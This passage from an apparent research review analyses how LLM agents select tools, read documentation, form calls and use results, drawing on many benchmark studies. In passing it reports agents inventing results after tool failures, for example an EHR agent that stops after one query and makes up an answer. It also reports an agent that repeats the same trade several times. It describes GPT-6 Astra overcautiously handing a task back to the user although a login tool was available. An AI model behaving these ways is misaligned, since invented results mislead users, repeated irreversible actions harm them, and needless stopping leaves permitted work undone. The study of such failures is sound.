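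The gain in accuracy is also somewhat exaggerated because the 93.1 and 87.1 percent refer to different sets of requests. A short list tends to include the right function when the request is easy. Some errors on longer lists may not be real errors either, because the library contains both "calc_area_triangle" and "calculate_triangle_area", but only one counts as correct for a given request.

How a system shortens the list of tools matters more than how short the list is. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) ran four models on 102 simulated tasks with 100 tools. The models completed 83 percent of the tasks when they could see every tool, 72 percent when they saw only the ten best keyword matches at each step, and 61 percent when they saw only the best five. When they saw only the tools whose inputs were available, 5.7 on average, they completed 65 percent.

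The paper's own method gave 99 percent. It records what information each tool requires and produces, then finds the shortest sequence of tools that leads to the goal. The agent sees only the next tool in that sequence. For example, moving a dentist appointment requires an event number, so the method first shows "search_events", which finds the number, and then "update_event". A keyword search might also offer "create_event" and "delete_event", which concern the calendar but do not help.

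When only one tool is visible, however, the method has already chosen it for the model, using a complete and correct description of every tool and of the goal, which real libraries rarely provide. The benefit also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion rate rose from 48 to 94 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools visible. For Sonnet 4, the main gain was a drop in average token use from 24,858 to 1,819 per task.

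### Clearer names

The evidence on names is mixed. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) varied one part of a tool's entry at a time. Changing the tool's name clearly affected selection in only 6 of 29 comparisons. Changing the server's name did so in 19 of 29, but these effects were smaller than those of changing the argument schema, and two went in the opposite direction.

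When tools differed only in name, models often chose by their order in the list. In a task that involved creating an issue, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models picked the first tool in 79 to 96 percent of trials. This suggests that a better name won't reliably decide the choice between similar tools. Picking the first tool is not necessarily a fault, though, because tools that are otherwise identical should work equally well.

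Renaming a tool probably matters more when its original name is obscure. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that small models performed better after the PA-Tool method renamed tools using terms the models had already learned. Three people with software development experience also rated the new names for 199 tools as clearer on average. They strongly preferred "ascii_converter" to "Figlet", the name of a program that turns text into large letters made of characters. But they preferred "ProductComparison" to its replacement, "compare_options", which doesn't mention products. Renaming can therefore make similar tools harder to tell apart if it removes the detail that distinguishes them.

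### A separate selector

A developer can also give the choice of tool to a separate component. Kadekodi and colleagues trained small add-ons for Qwen-2.5-7B. One add-on chooses among an application's tools, and each tool has its own add-on that writes its arguments. This raised the score on the file tasks from 16 to 61.5 percent. A single add-on trained in the ordinary way on the same examples to do both jobs scored 39 percent.

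The comparison favours separation, but it does not show how much the selector alone contributed, because the arguments also had their own add-ons. The method also needs upkeep, since each new tool requires retraining the selector and training another add-on, which the researchers say takes less than ten hours.

In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) built a selector that needs no training and uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. Chen had three small models score the candidate function names for 900 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, and the highest-scoring name was wrong in 198. In 80 percent of those failures, the correct function had received more attention than any other candidate, compared with 21 percent expected by chance.

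Rearranging the prompt did little to fix these failures. Moving the correct function to the top recovered 18.2 percent of them, and listing it twice recovered 16.7 percent. Increasing the model's attention to the correct function recovered 90.9 percent, but that requires knowing the correct function in advance. Chen's selector works without this knowledge. When the model's two best candidates have close scores, it picks whichever of the top three receives the most attention. This raised the share of correct choices from 78.0 to 89.9 percent.

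That gain depends on the unusual way the models had to choose. When they wrote their calls normally, they named the correct function 92.9 percent of the time, more often than the selector did. Forcing the selector's choice on the models also damaged the rest of the call, and the share of calls with both the right function and the right arguments was 19.1 points lower than with normal writing. Giving them the selector's choice as a hint avoided this damage but improved on normal writing by only 1.8 points, which could be chance.

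## Reading the documentation

Even with the right document in its context, an agent still has to learn from it how to use the tool. Suppose the Cockcroft-Gault calculator accepts creatinine only in mg/dL. An agent can get the unit wrong for three reasons. The documentation may not give the unit. The model may overlook the unit or fail to use it when the documentation does give it. Or the model may rely on its memory of another calculator that takes µmol/L, even with the correct unit in its context.

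An agent can also correct an earlier mistake by reading the documentation. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (Han, Uzuoka and Ueda, 2026) describes an agent that operates PFC, a program that simulates soil as a collection of particles. To set the velocity of one ball, the agent tries to open a manual page called "ball velocity", which does not exist. The system returns a list of 20 commands for balls, and the agent opens "ball property". That page covers the properties of contact models, not velocity, so the agent returns to the list and opens "ball attribute", the right command. The search takes 4,291 tokens, less than 2 percent of the manual. The agent could recover because the wrong page made clear what it covered, which many tool descriptions do not.

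### When the documentation leaves something out

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. They derived six components of a good description from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources. Three language models scored every description from 1 to 5 on each component, and an average below 3 counted as a defect.

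| Component | What a good description provides | Tools with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does | 56% |
| Guidelines | When and how to use it | 89.3% |
| Limitations | Known constraints and cases where it may fail | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | The meaning of each argument | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | At least three or four sentences, more for a complex tool | 79.1% |
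| Examples | Samples of correct use | 77.9% |

The descriptions of 97.1 percent of the tools had at least one defect, with no significant difference between official and community servers. The whole description of PayPal's invoice tool is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." But under the strict standard used, a single clear sentence about a simple tool is too short even if a model can use the tool correctly from it, so this figure does not mean that nearly all tools are hard to use.

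The description of one tool for historical stock prices calls for either "period" or "start and end" but omits the exact names and format of the date arguments. In a scenario that Hasan and colleagues describe, users ask about a particular month, and the agent, lacking these details, uses "period" and downloads several years of prices. With a revised description that names start_date and end_date and gives their format, the agent requests only the dates it needs.

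*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models with documentation that stated the range of a number but not its meaning, for example that priority is an integer from 1 to 4. Agents that had not used the tool before succeeded in 63 percent of tasks, mostly by following their default assumptions. When the task required a month number, they were right in every run where January was 1, but in only 40 percent of runs where January was 0. Such conventions also differ in real software, such as the to-do app Todoist, where priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others.

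Documentation can also contradict itself. *SPRING-5* (2026) examined 121 requests that neither of two models answered correctly. The models chose the right function for 119 of them, so selection was rarely the problem. In 72 cases (59.5 percent), a better description of the function could have fixed the error. One function's "year" argument was declared as an integer but had the default value "dontcare", which is text. Leaving the argument out would have worked, but the description didn't include that option. In 78 of the 121 cases, both models made the same rejected call, which suggests a problem in the text or the answer key rather than random error.

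### Why fuller descriptions can hurt

Hasan and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite the descriptions, adding examples and limitations from actual runs of the tools. They tested the new versions on the 231 tasks of MCP-Universe.

| Model | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Steps per task, original | Steps per task, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
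| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

Success rose by a median of 5.85 points, and the number of steps rose by a median of 67.46 percent. The extra steps may be useful. In one navigation task, the agent took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of 11 checks instead of 8.

The increase in steps is uncertain because the researchers ran only Qwen3-Next with both the original and the new descriptions. For the other three models, the figures for the original descriptions came from the earlier MCP-Universe study. Qwen3-Next took fewer steps with the new descriptions, but it received a shorter version of them, without examples or explanations of the arguments.

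Results got worse in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and task type (16.67 percent). Three of these declines were by a single task each. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 completed 10 web-search tasks instead of 15, but the search service for those tasks had also changed. These declines are therefore weak evidence that fuller descriptions do harm.

Tests with only parts of the new descriptions help show how extra text might hurt. On financial tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 67.5 percent of the time with only the purpose and guidelines, compared with 57.5 percent with the full text. The guidelines for the stock-price tool included a useful instruction to set the end date one day late, because the tool returned the previous day's closing price. The limitations section included a vague warning about a "contradiction" that the model would have to resolve. Hasan and colleagues argue that such text dilutes the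 useful instructions.

On location tasks, however, the full text did better than the purpose and guidelines alone (31 percent versus 20 percent). Both differences come from only four or five tasks. Across the five combinations of model and task type tested, no set of components was always best, and removing the examples made no significant difference.

### When the model does not use what it has read

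Extra text may also hurt simply by making the input longer. *Lost in the Middle* (2024) showed that models make the least use of information in the middle of a long text. *General Decision Models* (2026) found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, with inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. A wrong answer in such a test could mean either that the model did not find the information or that it found the information but failed to use it.

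Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether longer inputs impair problem solving even when models can retrieve the necessary information. They inserted irrelevant text into short problems, between the necessary information and the question. In a separate test, they asked two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to recite the information and the question word for word. With inputs of up to 15,000 tokens, the models recited at least 91.8 percent of the problems exactly, but they solved far fewer problems than they did without the added text.

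Distraction was only part of the cause, because accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank spaces. In one case, a model had to find x3 from three facts: x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, it correctly worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and stopped without finding x3.

Du and colleagues also blocked the models from attending to the added tokens, so the only remaining change was the greater distance between the information and the question. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 fell from 97 to 47 percent. The test most like reading tool documentation was a coding task in which the information was a function's definition and description. On that test, Llama's score fell from 57.3 to 7.3 percent and Mistral's from 34.8 to 26.9 percent. The researchers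 link the decline to a bias about word positions that models acquire in training.

Larger commercial models held up better. After 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's score fell by 7 points, while Gemini's rose by 6.2. (The paper's results for Claude are hard to interpret because it lists identical figures for two different tests.)

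These models are no longer current, but newer studies suggest that the problem persists. *LEAPS* (2026) compared inputs from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. As inputs grew, models recalled information fairly steadily but got worse at tracking a value through a series of changes. An agent may have similar trouble combining a default setting on one page of a manual with an exception on another.

One possible reason is that models reason less when their input is longer. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18 percent on average, and longer additions shortened it by 50 percent. In a more detailed test on 30 problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from material they receive, found that extra reasoning effort helped more with long inputs than with short ones.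 Most models solved about 25 to 35 percent of its tasks when the material was up to 4,000 tokens long, and 5 to 10 percent when it was over 32,000. Longer material also contains more to learn, so length alone may not explain that drop.

Du and colleagues' remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contains only the copied text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of input, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about documents. An agent could do the same with a long manual by copying out the required units, defaults and restrictions before it writes the call, but the method works only if the model copies the right passages.

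### Which parts of the documentation help

In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on programming libraries that were probably unfamiliar. Each task was to fill in a missing line of code, given the code before it and the expected output. For the Ibis library, four models completed an average of 19.3 percent of the tasks without documentation and 74.2 percent with the right function's documentation. For Pandas, a much more popular library, the figures were 56.3 and 91.0 percent. Documentation therefore helped more with the less familiar library.

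Chen and colleagues built each task in their main tests from the example in the documentation, so the example contained the answer. In those tests, removing the example code hurt performance the most, while removing the list of arguments made little difference. They then tested 133 functions from another library, Ivy, with documentation whose example differed from the task.

| Model | No documentation | Full documentation | Documentation without the example |
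|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6% | 78.9% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9% | 85.0% | 83.5% |

Four of the five models did better without the example, because they tended to copy it even where the task required something else. The exception was the one model trained to reason before answering. In one task, the example used the setting "VALID", and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B copied it although the task needed "SAME". With four more examples, two for each setting, the model chose correctly. Several different examples can therefore show a model which parts to change.

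### When memory competes with the document

A model that knows an older version of a library may follow its memory instead of the new documentation. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with 270 real changes to Python libraries, all made after the training data of the 11 tested models ended. The models were fairly old and mostly small. Given only a short note about each change, they at least partly adopted it in 74.6 percent of cases, and 42.6 percent of that code ran. Adding the full documentation raised these figures to 92.9 and 66.4 percent. Multiplying each pair of averages gives an overall success rate of roughly 32 percent with the note alone and 62 percent with the documentation.

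Models had the most trouble with changes to existing functions. Even with documentation, they adopted 87.1 percent of these changes, compared with 96.7 percent of new functions, which had no older version to remember. This fits the idea that memory of the older version interferes, but a change to an existing function often involves a single argument, so it is also easier to overlook.

The remaining errors are similarly ambiguous. Ashik and colleagues analysed 195 cases in which the models received the documentation and instructions to reason and check their work, but still wrote code that ignored the change. Just 16.4 percent of these used only the old function, while 42.1 percent left out what the change required. When the models did adopt the change, the instructions raised the share of runnable code from 66.4 to 73.9 percent.

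Xu and colleagues provide stronger evidence, although they studied an agent's memory of its own earlier work rather than what a model learned in training. In one test, an agent scheduled a meeting with a calendar tool that listed participants in a field called "attendees". The researchers then renamed the field "guests" and asked for another meeting. The agent wrote "attendees" again, even though the new tool definition was in its context. The calendar ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting without participants.

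When the tool definition showed the change, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 49 percent of tasks. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88 to 100 percent, depending on the kind of change, so the necessary information was available and usable. Agents whose earlier task had used the current version always succeeded, so the difference came from what the agents had learned earlier, not from the longer conversation.

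In other tests, the change appeared only in documentation that the agent had to look up. At most 6 percent of experienced agents opened it before their first attempt. When the documentation did not explain what a number meant, experience with an outdated version lowered success from 63 to 23 percent, while experience with the current version raised it to 100 percent.

Telling agents that the tool had changed barely helped. Telling them to read the documentation helped only when the instruction appeared next to the user's request and the documentation contained the answer. Having agents check the result after each change was effective, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

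## Making the call and using the result

An agent that has read the right documentation still has to fill in the arguments, make its calls in the right order, respond to errors and use what the tool returns. It can fail at any of these steps, and often the tool still runs without reporting an error.

### Valid calls with wrong values

In the kidney example, the unconverted creatinine value of 106 is still a valid argument if the schema requires only a number. The calculator then returns a clearance of about 0.75 mL/min instead of 67.

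A range check would catch this mistake, but it would miss unit errors that produce a possible value. If the agent entered the creatinine correctly but gave the patient's weight in pounds (159), the result would be about 147 mL/min. That is more than twice the true figure but still possible, so the patient could receive too much of the drug.

When the strongest models get arguments wrong, they nearly always make a valid call with wrong values. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited seven such models and found that only 2.1 percent of their failed calls broke the schema, while the rest had wrong values.

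Yu and colleagues trace these errors to the structure of the arguments. Some values belong several layers deep in nested lists. Some arguments are required only when another has a certain value, and this rule often appears only in the written description. Other values must come from an earlier call's result, which can contain dozens of fields.

To measure the problem separately, the researchers gave models the right tool, its specification and the results of earlier calls, and asked only for the arguments. On NESTFUL, a benchmark of nested calls, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the reference on every argument in 33.4 percent of calls when it had no worked examples. On the researchers' own benchmark of cloud-networking tools, a small model they had trained scored 79.8 out of 100 when each correct field earned credit, but only 33.1 percent of its calls matched completely. Exact matching can be too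 strict, because it fails a call that includes a harmless optional argument missing from the reference.

Wang and colleagues list two kinds of unit error separately. The agent may mistake µmol/L for mg/dL when it takes the value from the record, or it may recognise the unit but fail to convert the value. One remedy is to have a separate tool do the conversion. *MeNTi* (2024), an early system for medical calculators, has the model compare each value's unit with the one in the documentation and request a conversion tool if they differ.

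A correct call can still return a wrong result if the tool itself is faulty. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* describes a system that extracts each measurement with its unit, for example 106 and "µmol/L", and leaves the conversion to a calculator program. The system extracted 97.47 percent of the required values correctly and gave the right final answer in 86.73 percent of 1,100 cases. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 came from errors in extracting the inputs and 66 from errors in the calculator programs, which GPT-5.5 had written. The system had checked each program on only eight randomly chosen examples, which can miss errors in rarely used parts of a formula.

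### Finding tools and calling them in a live market

*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) scored tool discovery and tool calls separately. Its agents traded cryptocurrencies and US shares with simulated money for about 30 days, making decisions every four hours. In the tool-use part of the study, each agent always had five basic tools, such as those for checking prices and placing trades, and could request others from a library of 305.

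| Model | Relevance of tools found | Valid call rate | Return on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.920 | 0.998 | 5.73% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.805 | 0.666 | 7.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.785 | 0.825 | 7.09% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.736 | 0.978 | 2.55% |

Qwen3-Max had the lowest score for finding tools but made almost no invalid calls. Grok-4.20 found more relevant tools, yet about a third of its calls failed the validity test. GPT-5.4 did well on both measures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that finding a tool and calling it are separate abilities.

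For the first column, the researchers rated every tool in the library from 0 to 4 for its relevance to trading. The score is the average rating of the tools that a search returned, divided by 4, so it does not show how often a model found the right tool. Three tools rated 4, 3 and 2 would score 0.75, whether or not they included the one the agent needed. A decision round without a scored search counts as zero, so a model that searches less often can also get a lower score. The two columns are therefore not stage success rates that can be multiplied together.

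The valid call rate is stricter than a schema check. It excludes calls with invalid arguments, calls that return an error or nothing, and repeated calls that have no effect. But a request for the price history of the wrong company would still count as valid. The rate also does not measure whether the agent understood the result or used it in its decision.

Grok-4.20 earned the highest return with the lowest valid call rate. This is weak evidence about the value of valid calls, because the ranking by return changed repeatedly during the month, while the ranking by overall tool score stayed the same. Returns over a single month depend heavily on the market.

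### Calls that depend on one another

Some arguments are unknown until the agent has made another call. *EHR-MCP* (2025) describes an agent that had to look up a patient's weight and creatinine in hospital records before calculating creatinine clearance. The patient had no blood test on the day the agent searched, so the first query returned no creatinine value. In one run, the agent widened the date range, found a value of 0.86 mg/dL and calculated a clearance of 113.6 mL/min. In another run for the same patient, it stopped after the first query and made up an answer.

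*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that agents often fail at tasks with several calls because they misjudge which calls depend on which, rather than because they choose the wrong tool. Copying values from one call to the next may be easier. In the error analysis of *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration* (2026), models made far fewer mistakes with values from earlier results than with values from the user's request, and their most common failure was stopping early after an argument error. On MCP-Atlas, models also stop early or combine correct results incorrectly. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) cites evidence that even capable models carry outdated values forward as chains of calls grow longer.

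The order of steps matters most when a call changes something. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) proposes that an agent must read the current state before changing it, get the user's confirmation before a destructive action, and never repeat a change that is unsafe to repeat. For example, an agent can safely move a meeting to 3 p.m. twice, but submitting the same purchase twice buys the goods twice.

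Zhao and colleagues discarded one run because of this kind of repetition. Gemini-3.1-Pro placed a trade and then checked its account, but the account data lagged and did not yet show the new position. The agent treated the trade as delayed and placed it again several times. The researchers did not count the run against the model because the lag was a defect in the platform. The third rule would still have prevented the repeated trades, while checking the arguments alone would not.

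### Error messages that agents cannot follow

When a tool does report an error, the wording of the message can determine whether the agent recovers. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, September 2026) covers 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. Of these, 949 included instructions on what to do next, and half of those instructions depended on something the server could not know, such as whether the caller could open a terminal. For problems with login credentials, 62 of 67 instructions called for a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page. These steps are possible for a developer but not for an agent that can only call the server's tools.

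Xu and Wu tested five OpenAI models on 168 scenarios from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. They replayed each task up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and let the model continue after one of several error messages. In 24 scenarios, the agent's login had expired. The agent could recover by calling a login tool with the credentials it had used earlier in the conversation and then repeating the failed call.

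One message stated only the cause, such as the lack of an authenticated session. A second added an instruction to run a terminal command, and a third named the login tool instead. The table shows how often each model recovered.

| Model | Cause only | Cause and terminal command | Loss from the command, in points | Cause and login tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 18 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 35 | 89% |
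| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 39 | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 69 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 26 | 88% |
| Average | 82% | 45% | 37 | 84% |

Adding the terminal command to the message lowered the recovery rate of GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, far more than that of the older GPT-5.5. Astra could log in, since it recovered in 75 percent of trials when the message gave only the cause. When the message also gave the command, Astra usually stopped and left the repair to the user, for example by asking the user to sign in, although the login tool was available.

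Xu and Wu call this literal compliance. A model that gives more weight to written instructions is more likely to treat the command as the required repair. If it cannot run the command, it hands the task back. A model that follows instructions less closely may ignore the command and log in. This explanation fits the warning in OpenAI's guidance that Astra can take boundaries written for earlier models too seriously and may return for review before finishing the work.

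The experiment shows that the added sentence caused the loss, but not why the loss was larger for Astra. All five models come from one company, and they differ in more than how closely they follow instructions. Stopping could be the right choice in some real systems, where a user may not want an agent to log in again without permission. That argument is weaker here because the agent had already used the same credentials earlier in the conversation.

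Error messages that named the login tool raised average recovery from 45 to 84 percent, but messages that stated only the cause raised it to 82 percent, so most of the gain came from removing the unusable advice. Agent developers cannot rewrite other people's servers, but they can get the same benefit by filtering the messages. When Xu and Wu had GPT-6 Luna delete any instructions from the error messages before the models received them, recovery also reached 82 percent.

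Deleting instructions would be a mistake for some other errors. When a server rejected a call because of a rate limit, "Wait before retrying." led to recovery in only 6 percent of trials, and stating the cause alone did no better. Telling the agent to wait a few seconds and naming the call to repeat raised recovery to 88 percent. Even the uninformative message "Operation failed." led to recovery in 59 percent of trials, apparently because agents unaware of the limit tried again. The test favoured retrying because an immediate second call always succeeded, which a real rate limit does not guarantee.

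The wording of the error message made little difference when the agent's own call was at fault. Agents that sent a fuel amount as the text "40 gallons" when the tool needed a number recovered in 79 to 83 percent of trials across the different wordings. This suggests that agents can repair many unit and format errors once a tool rejects the call. A calculator that accepts 106 as a creatinine value in mg/dL returns no error to prompt a correction.

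### Carrying the result into the answer

After a tool fails, an agent may report a result that it never obtained. In tests with deliberate faults, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (November 2026) found that agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68 percent of runs and confidently made up an answer in 6 to 26 percent. Faults that returned partial data were the most dangerous, leading to made-up answers in up to 38 percent of runs, while agents tended to report the failure honestly when a tool refused outright. Agents usually went wrong by accepting the incomplete data when it first arrived, before any retry. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that ordinary benchmarks that score only the final answer count an invented result and an honest report of failure as equally wrong.

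Agents can also misuse the result of a call that worked. Soni (July 2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested this with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the agent needed a tool, and the tool returned a value that differed from what a model would probably guess or remember. The other 250 were control tasks, which offered the same tools but required none. Soni distinguishes four failures:

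- **Tool skip:** the model does not make a working call when it needs one.
- **Result ignore:** it calls the tool but does not use the returned value.
- **Output fabrication:** it calls the tool but adds invented details to the answer.
- **Unnecessary tool use:** it calls a tool on a control task.

A set of fixed rules and two language models each labelled every run, and the majority label was final. The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, used the tool cleanly in 86.33 percent of the tasks that needed one. The table compares it with two pairs of models that have similar totals.

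| Model | Clean use | Tool skip | Result ignore | Output fabrication | Unnecessary tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini have almost the same rate of clean use, but they need different improvements. When Qwen3.6-27B called the tool, it used the result correctly about 99 percent of the time, so nearly all its failures came from skipping the call. GPT-5.4-Mini skipped fewer calls but used the result correctly after only about 92 percent of the calls it made. If these rates held and both models always called the tool, Qwen3.6-27B would lead by about seven percentage points.

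Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B differ mainly on the control tasks. The Llama model called a tool in about 76 percent of the tasks that needed one and 78 percent of those that did not, so its calls hardly depended on need. Soni's description of the model as always calling tools is therefore not quite accurate.

For most of the models, skipping the tool was a much larger problem than ignoring its result. However, the tasks were short, with one round of tool use and a prescribed answer format, so they do not test whether an agent can keep track of a result through a long task.

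ToolFailBench also rewards agents for trusting surprising results. This is right when the tool is correct, as it always is in the benchmark, but a clearance of 0.75 mL/min is surprising because the input was wrong. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested how agents respond to results based on a bad argument. The study used seven older models, including GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. After the model wrote its first call, the software replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, for example Manchester instead of London. (*ToolRobustBench*, from the same year, disturbs different stages of a tool call.)

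Across 1,085 pairs of runs, having software change an argument after the agent had written it raised the error rate from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and every call was valid, errors rose from 26.3 to 71.0 percent. In total, 286 tasks went from a correct answer to a wrong one, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the right value. This error was harder to catch than an agent's own mistake, because the agent could detect it only from the result and not by rereading its call.

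Some apparent failures to use a tool came from the software around the model. Gemini-2.0-Flash often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the software accepted the answer without running the call. About half of Gemini's answers in the unaltered runs reported invented results. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 percent of runs with this software and in 93.5 percent with the model's standard calling format.

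Automatic grading can hide the harm caused by a wrong argument. Three language models graded the 1,085 pairs by comparing each answer with a description of the task. Their grades showed errors rising by only 2.5 points, whereas Gurram's direct check of the calls and values showed a rise of 22 points. The descriptions did not include the correct values, so the graders could not detect when a plausible temperature was for the wrong city.

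## Where failures concentrate in complete agents

Researchers measure how often each stage causes a complete agent to fail by running agents on whole tasks and sorting the failures by cause. Tests of a single stage do not show this. One of the largest studies of this kind introduced MCP-Atlas, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues later used to test SING.

### How MCP-Atlas works

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 expert-written tasks for 36 working MCP servers with 220 tools. Each task gives the model 6 to 37 tools, 15.2 on average, and requires two to eight of them. The rest are distractors, mostly similar in kind to the necessary tools. Nearly all tasks (98.6 percent) need tools from at least two servers, and the requests never name a tool or server.

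The model's list already includes every tool it needs, so it does not search a library, and this version of the benchmark cannot record a retrieval failure. Shi and colleagues added the retrieval stage themselves.

In one task, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on controls over online advertising, and asks when their company's most engaging advertising campaign began and where it ran. Of the 12 tools listed, the agent needs three, which search for papers, search the company's Notion workspace and query a Notion database. In a run published by Scale AI, which created the benchmark, GLM-4.5 found the abstract but looked for the campaigns in a separate store of notes. It told the user it had found nothing there, without having queried Notion.

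To score answers, the experts split each correct answer into factual claims, 4.7 per task on average. A language model scores the agent's answer 1, 0.5 or 0 on each claim, and the agent passes the task if the average is at least 0.75. GLM-4.5 covered two of the five claims about the paper and the campaigns, so it scored 0.4 and failed. The route an agent takes to its answer does not affect the score.

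Pass rates ranged from 40.2 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82.2 percent for Meta's Muse Spark. An answer can pass with some facts missing. If the pass threshold were 0.90, Muse Spark's rate would fall to 71.2 percent and GPT-5.5's would fall from 75.3 to 56.4 percent. The rates also depend slightly on the judge. When two other models scored the same answers, Muse Spark's pass rates were 79.1 and 79.6 percent.

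Newer models do better. As of late October 2026, Scale AI's leaderboard listed Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1 percent, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2, Claude Opus 5 at 85.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 81.8, each with a margin of error of about two points. Even the best model failed about one task in eight, although all the tools it needed were on a short list.

### What went wrong in 6,900 failures

For each failed task, a language model compared the agent's run with a reference solution and picked one main cause from a list of 11. It diagnosed about 6,900 failures across the 20 models.

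| Main cause | What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool-related** | | **36.7%** |
| No tool used | The agent answered from memory | 10.5% |
| Failed error recovery | It repeated a failing call or gave up | 10.3% |
| Wrong tool | It chose a tool that could not do the job | 9.0% |
| Malformed call | It used the right tool with wrong or missing arguments | 6.9% |
| **Cognitive** | | **63.3%** |
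| Early stopping | It answered before finishing the steps | 18.7% |
| Task misunderstanding | It answered a different question | 15.1% |
| Faulty synthesis | It combined correct results wrongly | 12.0% |
| Misread result | It took the wrong row or field from a result | 7.6% |
| Invented fact | It stated something no tool had returned | 4.1% |
| Logical error | It reasoned wrongly from correct data | 4.1% |
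| Ignored condition | It disregarded a limit set in the request | 1.7% |

Bandi and colleagues conclude that most remaining failures happen after the agent has access to its tools, when it must understand the task, gather enough evidence and combine the results. The 63.3 percent attributed to cognitive causes overstates how many failures occur after a tool call, because an agent can misunderstand a task before it calls anything. Excluding misunderstood tasks, the cognitive causes add up to 48.2 percent.

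Early stopping is also hard to classify. An agent that stops halfway has failed to make a call it needed, much like one that never uses a tool. If early stopping counted as tool-related, tool-related failures would make up 55.4 percent of the total. Only four causes clearly involve handling what the tools returned: faulty synthesis, misread results, invented facts and logical errors. Together they account for 27.8 percent of failures.

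The list has no category for misreading documentation. An agent that enters the wrong unit because it misread the tool's description would be counted under malformed calls, and so would an agent that understood the description but copied the wrong number.

Models also differ widely in how often they fail by using no tool. Three of them, o3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, account for more than 60 percent of these failures. OpenAI's o3 Pro used no tool in 40.1 percent of its failures, although it is strong at mathematics and programming.

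In an older breakdown on Scale AI's leaderboard page, by contrast, tool-use errors caused between 47.5 and 68.5 percent of a model's failures, and agents called no tools in an average of 36.0 percent of failures. This breakdown appears to predate April 2026, when the company changed the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors and replaced a 20-turn limit with a limit of 100 tool calls. The set of models also changed, so the difference cannot be attributed to better agents alone.

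### Shares of failures and rates of failure

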